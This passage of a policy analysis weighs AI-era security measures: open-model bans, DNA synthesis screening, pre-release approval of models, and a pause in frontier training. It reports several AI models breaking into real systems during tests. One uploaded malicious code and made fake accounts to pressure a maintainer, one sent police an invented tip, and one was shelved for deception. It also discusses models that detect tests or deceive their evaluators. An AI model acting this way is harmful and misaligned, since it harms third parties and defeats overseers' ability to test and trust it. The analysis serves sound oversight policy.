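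On the other side, attackers can choose the victims who are slowest to patch, and many will remain for years. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes an industry executive who expects the worst damage in cameras, door controls and building systems, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom patch it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds criminals back, so a privately run model that helps them at many stages could change their whole business. GLM-5.3's refusals wouldn't stop them, since simple tricks got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time in Fasano and colleagues' tests. Those tests come from a competitor, but the Firefox experiment supports the same conclusion.

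Real attacks so far partly support both sides. In August, researchers found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). But the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

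The letter's claim is therefore probably right for browser makers and other developers who can ship a fix within days, and wrong for now about organisations that take weeks. It is unknown which effect is larger overall, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. The problem may be worse in biology, as Amodei argues, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software.

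The dispute over whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more doesn't affect the decision on a ban, because in either case American defenders would lose a useful tool and attackers would keep it. The dispute does matter for measures that would delay publication.

### Measures that would affect attackers

Testing models before release could delay publication if the developer's country takes part. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Zhipu has taken a small step by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it, which lengthened a head start of about five months by a tenth. The delay would be longer if testers could hold back a dangerous model until vendors had fixed the flaws it found, and if their tests were reliable.

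Controls on chips and distillation act earlier and don't need Beijing's consent. In the model of catch-up used above for chip exports, losing every smuggled and rented chip would delay Chinese developers by a little over three months. If cyber ability followed the same pattern, the defenders' head start would grow from about five months to about eight. Anthropic added protections against distillation in October, according to Zhou. One stops users from altering the conversation history, which is a way to extract the model's reasoning. The value of such controls does depend on how dangerous open models are, which is disputed, because the controls postpone the harm from misuse for everyone.

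Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants America to publish safer open models of its own. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and that agencies prefer such models where they suit the work. Closed developers could also sell American open developers the right to distil their models. This would reduce dependence on foreign models and the risk of hidden flaws, without the drawbacks of a ban. It wouldn't do much about misuse, because an attacker would choose the least restricted model. It could even make misuse worse if the subsidised models matched the best closed ones, since defenders would have no head start. Hedlin hopes that American researchers can find ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and make the safeguards hard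 to strip out. The subsidy should probably depend on whether they succeed.

Better defences help no matter which country a model comes from. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to users faster. Governments could pay to replace old devices and help hospitals install updates. The November attacks suggest that ordinary precautions would stop most of what attackers now do with open models.

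## Requiring DNA synthesis screening whatever the uplift

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one defence against a biological attack that works no matter which AI model the attacker uses. Laboratories all over the world buy DNA made to order, almost always for legitimate research. A supplier that screens its orders can refuse to send a dangerous sequence to someone with no good reason to have it. Governments have to decide whether to require every supplier to screen its orders.

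People who disagree about uplift (how much more someone can do with an AI model than without one) mostly agree about screening. The 2026 open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks legislators to require screening for both DNA orders and the machines that make DNA. HEAL Security, a site that reposted the letter, describes wide agreement on stronger screening, from the heads of the major AI laboratories to AI sceptics and safety organisations.

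### How screening works

A supplier's software compares each order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's identity. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine developers need pathogen DNA too. Staff ask what the order is for and can fill it, refuse it or report it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends that suppliers and resellers verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer.

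Suppliers started screening voluntarily. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. Such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but the story drew a lot of attention, and in 2009 five major suppliers formed a consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol.

Presidents Biden and Trump have since both signed orders that made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that screen, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Biden's 2023 order led to a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under Trump's May 2025 order, the White House replaced that framework on November 5, 2026 with a stricter policy, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid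 Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

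The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap.

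Britain's screening guidance, issued in 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the Act will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states approve it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty, because they will want to keep selling to American customers.

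### What it costs

Reliable figures for the total cost of screening are hard to find. Suppliers can check sequences with open-source software, so most of the expense is probably staff time spent on flagged orders and unfamiliar customers, plus delays for researchers. These costs don't fall as fast as the price of DNA, so they make up a growing share of what an order costs.

When screening is voluntary, careful suppliers are at a competitive disadvantage. Gammack, who heads a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible suppliers already screen and need a level playing field. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help innovation and make it harder for some companies to shape the rules in their favour. The industry therefore has a commercial reason to ask for regulation, so its support is weaker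 evidence that the policy is worthwhile, though decent evidence that companies can afford it.

### Why the choice survives the dispute over uplift

Let *D* be the expected yearly harm from biological attacks if AI gave no help, and *u* the factor by which AI multiplies it. If compulsory screening prevents a fraction *f* of the harm and costs *C* a year, then

Net value of screening = *f* × *D* × *u* − *C*

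Compare this with a safeguard that makes an AI model refuse dangerous requests. At best it removes the harm that AI adds, so if it prevents a fraction *g* of that,

Net value of the model safeguard = *g* × *D* × (*u* − 1) − *C*

Someone who thinks AI provides no uplift sets *u* to 1. The model safeguard then has a cost but no benefit, while screening still prevents *f* × *D* of harm. If that exceeds *C*, screening is worthwhile even without uplift, and any higher *u* strengthens the case, provided that *f* doesn't fall too much.

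Both sceptics of AI biorisk and those worried about it also have reasons to focus on the physical step. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the research so far didn't support the idea that public language models could significantly raise biological risk by providing information and help with planning. It criticised that research for neglecting other stages of an attack, such as getting the materials. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) takes the danger from AI much more seriously, but it too points out that turning any design into a physical agent requires synthetic DNA, which advice from a chatbot can't supply.

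The two views differ over whom screening would mostly stop. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplied the number of people of each type by the share who could make a virus and the share who would try in a given year. With his rounded inputs, the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology make up about half of the capable people who would try today, before subtracting those who would be stopped. If AI coached novices in both laboratory work and planning, that share would fall to about a tenth, because many more people without such doctorates could make a virus.

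Righetti estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the coaching and 1.0% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work. Their median was similar to his without coaching but lower with it, at 8,000 deaths a year. Their range without coaching went as low as 100 deaths a year.

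The table applies the break-even method to these figures, using Righetti's value per death. Both screening costs are assumptions, and the larger is meant to be pessimistic.

| Expected deaths a year | Yearly harm | Share screening must prevent if it costs $100 million | Share if it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (reviewers' low end, no AI coaching) | $0.8 billion | 12% | Impossible |
| 2,000 (Righetti, no AI coaching) | $17 billion | 0.6% | 6% |
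| 8,000 (reviewers' median, AI coaching) | $67 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 14,000 (Righetti, AI coaching) | $117 billion | 0.09% | 0.9% |

If screening costs $100 million a year and prevents just 5% of the harm, it is worthwhile as long as lone attackers would otherwise kill at least 240 people a year on average. That is about an eighth of Righetti's estimate without AI coaching. So screening can be worthwhile even with no uplift, and it remains worthwhile as uplift rises unless AI also makes screening much less effective.

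That exception is a real possibility, because the planning help in Righetti's scenario includes advice on getting past defences such as screening. But the harm in his scenario is seven times what it would be without AI coaching, so screening could lose six-sevenths of its effectiveness and still prevent as many deaths. Screening might also be less effective if AI adds little, because attackers would then tend to be trained biologists, who are more likely than novices to know how to manage without a DNA supplier.

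The case for requiring screening still depends on how many people lone attackers kill and how much screening costs. Someone who thinks lone attackers kill 100 people a year on average and that screening costs $1 billion should oppose the requirement. That person disagrees with Righetti about terrorism and with the industry about costs, so more research on chatbots wouldn't change their mind.

### What forecasters expected screening to do

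A Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025 contains the most relevant forecasts of what screening would achieve. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance.

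| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the study's most encouraging result, but summaries differ on what produced it. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions only safeguards on language models and compulsory screening. The key findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* specify measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Further down, the same article says respondents also assumed that frontier models had to have closed weights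 and that major economies in general, not just the United States, required screening. The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, has the same fuller description.

The package therefore includes closed weights, and the 0.4% applies to a very different world from one in which anyone can download Kimi K3. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of screening. The memo charts the separate forecasts but gives no numbers for them. If the measures on models and the screening each removed the same proportion of the risk, either one alone would have cut it from 1.25% to about 0.7%, but that even split is a guess.

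Screening can be worth its cost even if the package's risk reduction isn't split evenly among its measures. The whole package removes 0.85 percentage points of risk. If screening accounted for only a tenth of that, and an epidemic is counted as a $1 trillion loss, it would prevent $850 million of expected harm a year. That is well above the assumed cost of $100 million, though a little below the pessimistic estimate of $1 billion.

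AI gained some of the abilities in the study much sooner than respondents expected. Most thought it wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 researchers at SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. AI had probably gained a second ability too, strong performance on long questions about making biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk was now 1.5%. Parry and colleagues later surveyed people who had seen how little AI helped novices in a laboratory, and the median estimate was 0.2%. The two surveys had different respondents, but the gap suggests that the test of virology knowledge predicted danger less well than the experts had assumed.

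If an epidemic costs $1 trillion and compulsory screening costs $100 million a year, screening would have to prevent 5% of the risk to break even under the 0.2% estimate, and about 0.7% under the 1.5% estimate. These percentages are slightly too low, because both surveys counted accidents as well as attacks and screening does little about accidents. Even so, the choice depends much less on which survey is right than on whether screening can stop at least one attack in ten or twenty.

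### Suppliers that don't screen

Whether screening can reduce the risk depends first on how many suppliers do it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It adds that partial coverage works only while attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, hope to pass 80% by 2030 and want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

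If both targets were met exactly, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of choosing one that would recognise a dangerous order. If the attacker knew which suppliers didn't screen, that chance would be close to zero, even at 99% coverage. The last few suppliers that don't screen therefore matter far more than their market share suggests, much as the last open route did for Chinese developers seeking chips.

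This is the main weakness of the new American policy. Suppliers with federally funded customers may screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers, which honest researchers need, but the list makes the remaining suppliers easier to identify. A law covering every supplier would solve this within the United States, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one that does so. Suppliers abroad would still be a problem unless their own governments acted or they wanted American business enough to comply.

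The benefit of a law also depends on how much screening companies already do voluntarily. The law changes only the paperwork for companies that already screen, so almost all of its benefit comes from those that don't. The fraction *f* in the calculation should therefore count only attacks that voluntary screening would have missed.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it. The new policy requires approved suppliers to sell machines that run only jobs authorised by a verified screener, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is stricter than the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale of the machines.

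But the rule applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a *Science* report in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that people could still misuse the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their plan, yet as far as they can tell nobody works full time on securing them. How much it matters that older machines are exempt depends on what they can make and who has access to them, which a survey of laboratories could establish fairly cheaply.

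Screening must also keep recognising dangerous sequences after someone has altered them, and Monrad and colleagues warn that many current methods may need updating as AI improves.

Gronvall also points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Monrad and colleagues' organisation is starting a separate programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less reliable than they had hoped.

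Funding could be a more immediate problem. NIST has to write the standards, verify the screening services and test suppliers within about a year, but the policy makes these duties subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that whether the money would arrive was uncertain. If expected harm is anywhere near Righetti's estimates, Congress could spend tens of millions of dollars on that testing and recover the cost by preventing less than 1% of the harm.

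## Approval before release and whether tests predict behaviour

A government that wants to approve AI models before release has to judge the models themselves, whereas a DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing anything about the model that may have helped to plan it. The government relies on pre-release evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and behaviour before its developer offers it to users. The case for approval therefore depends largely on how well those tests predict what a model will do in use.

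### Who could stop a model, and on what grounds

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two House proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

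The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. Like MONITOR, it relies on private auditors to evaluate models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials who wanted to block a model would have to justify the decision for that particular model. In the July version, the Commerce Department would have licensed the auditors, and only the very largest developers would have had to hire them (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

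The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Jacobs promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. During that time, officials could stop a model but wouldn't yet have the new tests to guide them.

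Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects, in Hashim's account, that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

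Other lawmakers have also proposed such powers. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A Senate draft under negotiation this September would have allowed the government to block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

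Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a White House executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. This was a sharp change from less than three months earlier, when the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, as IAPP points out. In late July, it was still unclear how a review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026).

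By October the White House had a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, developers already need something close to approval, but no statute specifies what they must show to get it.

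Commerce's June 12 licence requirement for foreign users led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which suggests why a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. Officials and company executives settled the matter in a rush of phone calls, according to Politico reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). There was no standing test that the models had failed and could later pass. Anthropic's draft bill would make a repeat much harder, because only Commerce could suspend a model and it would have to go to a judge to do so.

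The most important practical difference between these arrangements is what happens when the evidence about a model is inconclusive, as it often will be.

| Arrangement | Who tests | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | The developer has to wait |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors | The developer can release unless Commerce steps in |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Depends on the standards Commerce writes |
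| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The developer can release |
| White House reviews | Government | Formally, the developer decides |
| June licence requirement | No standing test | The developer needs a licence for foreign users |

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A missed danger is a dangerous model that passes the test. A false alarm is a harmless model that the test flags. Suppose developers want to release 1,000 models, of which 2% are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (All of these numbers are invented.)

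| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged models are dangerous, or about one in seven. The test is fairly good, but harmless models are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. In general, if *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches and *e* the share of harmless models it wrongly flags, then

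share of flagged models that are dangerous = *b* × *c* ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *e*)

Two people can accept the same test and still interpret a flag differently if they disagree about how common dangerous models are. Someone who thinks 20% of models are dangerous would expect two-thirds of flagged models to be dangerous.

A pass is more informative in this example. It lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.45%.

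If a judge had to find that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a single flag would fall far short, since on these figures it implies only a 14% chance. If a second, independent test of equal quality also flagged the model, the chance would rise to 57%, but requiring both flags would let about seven of the 20 dangerous models through instead of four. In practice, two tests tend to share blind spots, so the second would add less.

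### What the errors cost

The main alternative to approval is reporting. Developers can release models without permission but must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and officials step in when something goes wrong. This works well if the early harm is small and someone can still prevent further harm.

Let *h* be the harm that an average dangerous model would do and *v* the share of it that reporting would avert. Let *a* be the cost of stopping a harmless model, and *w* the cost of making any model wait for its review. If officials stop every flagged model, approval is better than reporting alone when

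16 × *h* × (1 − *v*) > 98 × *a* + 1,000 × *w*

If a false alarm costs $300 million and each wait costs $20 million, the right-hand side is $49.4 billion. The break-even harm then depends on how effective reporting is.

| Share of harm that reporting would avert | Harm per dangerous model at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $3.1 billion |
| Half | $6.2 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $31 billion |

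Approval therefore suits dangers that arrive all at once, such as an epidemic, or that nobody can reverse, such as misuse of published weights. Reporting suits harms that start small and repeat. Most of the misconduct developers have disclosed so far is of this kind. According to Politico coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny, none of the incidents reported by mid-October appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so the case for approval has to rest on worse incidents.

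As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act lets officials block a model without making developers wait before release. If evaluators finish soon after release, officials can stop the same 16 models and developers save the $20 billion cost of waiting. But the dangerous models can do harm before they are stopped. If a tenth of their harm would come in that period, and reporting would avert none of it, a compulsory wait is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do more than $12.5 billion of harm in total.

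A weakness of reporting is that someone has to notice the incident first. During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to a related Bot Mutiny item. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped while nobody knew what the model had done.

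### What happened to tested models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Tests can therefore find problems serious enough to stop a major product, though no statute required OpenAI to act on these findings.

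But we can't judge the tests' accuracy from this case, because nobody knows how the withheld model would have behaved after release. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a danger that OpenAI caught or a false alarm. Any approval system would have the same problem. Officials would learn about some of the dangers they missed, when released models behaved badly, but rarely about their false alarms. They could reduce the problem by letting a small group of customers use some of the flagged models under close monitoring, at least where the feared harm is limited, and comparing the results with the tests' predictions.

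The summer's cybersecurity incidents are evidence on the other side. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

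Meta and Google also confirmed that their models hacked other companies during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), respectively.

Anthropic already had customers using Mythos 5 by June 12, so whatever its earlier evaluation found didn't prevent the release. But the incidents are limited evidence about ordinary use, because most customers don't ask a model to attack something or falsely assure it that it is in a simulation. The testers did both, and the false assurance made the attacks look permissible.

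A more troubling incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, during a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, but when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

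An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack might have passed it, missing a problem that testing it in the situation would have revealed. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so some of that improvement may not carry over to real use.

Tests of ability can also overstate danger. A regulator who took o3's score on the virology troubleshooting test as proof of danger to the public would probably have raised a false alarm, since AI gave novices little help in Active Site's laboratory trial. Tests of conduct probably understate danger more often, because evaluators can't try every situation a model will encounter.

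None of these cases provides an error rate for the tests, and disasters alone wouldn't provide one soon. At 30 frontier models a year, the hypothetical 2% rate would mean one dangerous model about every 20 months, so it would take decades to tell whether a test catches 80% of them or 50%. Smaller misconduct by models is common enough to study. If developers had to report each time a model exceeded its permissions, researchers could compare those reports with the same model's test results. This would make a later approval system more accurate, which is a good reason to require reports now, whatever Congress decides about approval.

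### Skill, independence and time

How well a test predicts a model's behaviour depends partly on who runs the test and what they can see. An outsider using the finished model may only see it refuse harmful requests. Evaluators need a version without safeguards to learn what an attacker could do with the model, and they may also need logs of how the company's own staff use it to learn how it behaves during long tasks. Government evaluators working inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, would get both more easily.

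The evaluator also needs an incentive to test thoroughly. A developer loses sales from a false alarm, but other people bear much of the harm from a missed danger, so even an honest developer will tend to prefer a lenient auditor. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a developer could still hire someone more lenient next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that auditors who need no licence will compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

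Licensing auditors would help if the government withdrew licences for careless work. Liability, as in the SAFE AI Act, would address the incentive directly by making developers pay for more of the harm from dangers they miss. It can also work without tests that predict behaviour, because the court looks at what the model did. But no company could pay for the harm from an epidemic, so liability can't replace approval for the largest dangers.

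In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would have required CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't have blocked a release, and developers could have gone ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the effectiveness of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with reviews. If CAISI could finish 60% of its reviews in time, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models would catch only 48% of them before release. Making developers wait until the review is finished avoids the misses caused by late reviews, but then a staff shortage delays harmless models.

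More money would pay for more trials but wouldn't make each one faster. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If CAISI spent it all on laboratory trials like Active Site's, that would pay for about 50, each taking eight weeks.

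If each month's delay to a leading model costs $1 billion, an eight-week wait costs about $1.8 billion. With the invented error rates, the wait is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would cause at least about $117 billion of harm. An epidemic could easily cause that much, but most hacking would not. It therefore makes sense to require quick tests for most dangers and slower ones only where a model might help cause a catastrophe.

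A developer can also change a model after its review. The July FRONTIER Act counted computation from later substantial modifications when deciding which models it covered, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An approval system needs a similar rule for retesting, but the rule can't depend only on computation, because removing a model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, takes relatively little computation.

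### Harm before anyone releases the model

Approval before release does not limit what a model does inside the company that develops it. Developers use new models for their own work well before customers get them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company paused training in September after an unreleased research model gained limited internet access.

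If a quarter of the expected harm came before release, a rule that caught 80% of dangerous models at release could prevent at most 60% of the total. Harm before release matters little to people who worry mainly about criminal misuse, because criminals rarely have access to a model at that stage unless they steal the weights. For people who fear that a model will act against its developer, internal use may be more dangerous than release, because company staff are likely to give the model more computing power and access to the systems that train its successors.

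The SAFE AI Act would address this most directly because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require developers to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of their work. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July FRONTIER Act gave Commerce the power to suspend a model's development. Officials could use that power on internal models if they found out about them in time.

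Testing also creates risks. All the break-ins described above, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, happened during tests. A law that requires more realistic evaluations should also require evaluators to contain the tests securely, or it will cause some of the incidents it is supposed to prevent.

### A weak test and a very large risk

People who fear an existential catastrophe have a reason to want approval, since almost any cost looks small in comparison. Suppose the 1,000 models arrive over ten years, so that approval costs about $5 billion a year, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, as in the example about compute thresholds. Approval then breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by five in a million. That is about 0.2% of the total risk estimated by the median worried participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, but about 30% of the total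 risk estimated by the median sceptic, which is a lot to expect an imperfect test to remove.

So estimates of extreme risk matter much more to this decision than they did to DNA screening. But when the tests are weak, the calculation supports requiring approval less clearly than it seems to. Suppose a test catches only 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 25% of harmless ones. It stops six of the 20 dangerous models and 245 of the 980 harmless ones. Blocking a quarter of all models at random would stop, on average, five dangerous models and 245 harmless ones.

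Someone who thinks stopping six dangerous models justifies the approval system should therefore also find the lottery worthwhile. Nearly all the benefit comes from releasing fewer models, since the test catches only one more dangerous model than the lottery does. If the test is weak, believing that the risk is extreme is mainly a reason to slow down, which a government could do without building an approval system.

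A pass would also lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only slightly, from 2% to 1.9%. Customers might still trust an officially approved model more, and if they gave it access to power stations or weapons that they would otherwise have withheld, approval could increase the risk.

The results could be worse still if the most dangerous models are the hardest to catch. A model that would try to escape human control has a reason to behave well during evaluation. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models on average could catch nearly all of those that help with hacking and hardly any that would deceive their evaluators. People who mainly fear deception need to know the catch rate for deceptive models before they use the average to support approval.

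One reply is that approval would make the tests better. A developer that can't sell a model without convincing evidence of safety has a commercial reason to pay for research on evaluation. This is a fair argument for MONITOR only if officials can tell convincing evidence from a good score. Otherwise developers have an equally strong reason to adjust a model until it passes. With enough attempts, a dangerous model would probably pass by luck, so officials would need to see every failed attempt and keep some tests secret.

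For now, the evidence supports approval most strongly for dangers that evaluators can test for directly and that would be very hard to undo, especially help with a biological attack. For most hacking and smaller kinds of misconduct, it supports reporting, with a power to block release. For loss of control, extreme estimates of the risk are a reason to begin oversight inside the company, because a test at release may come too late and is least reliable for the models that matter most.

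## Delaying frontier training and what the time buys

Tests at release come too late for dangers that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. A developer can respond by slowing training. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

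A six-week delay in frontier training may postpone dangerous AI by less than six weeks, depending on how much progress continues during the delay, whether rivals slow down too, and how much AI already speeds up AI research. The value of the added time depends on whether safety work done now is worth more than the same work done later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stopped

Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using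 it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

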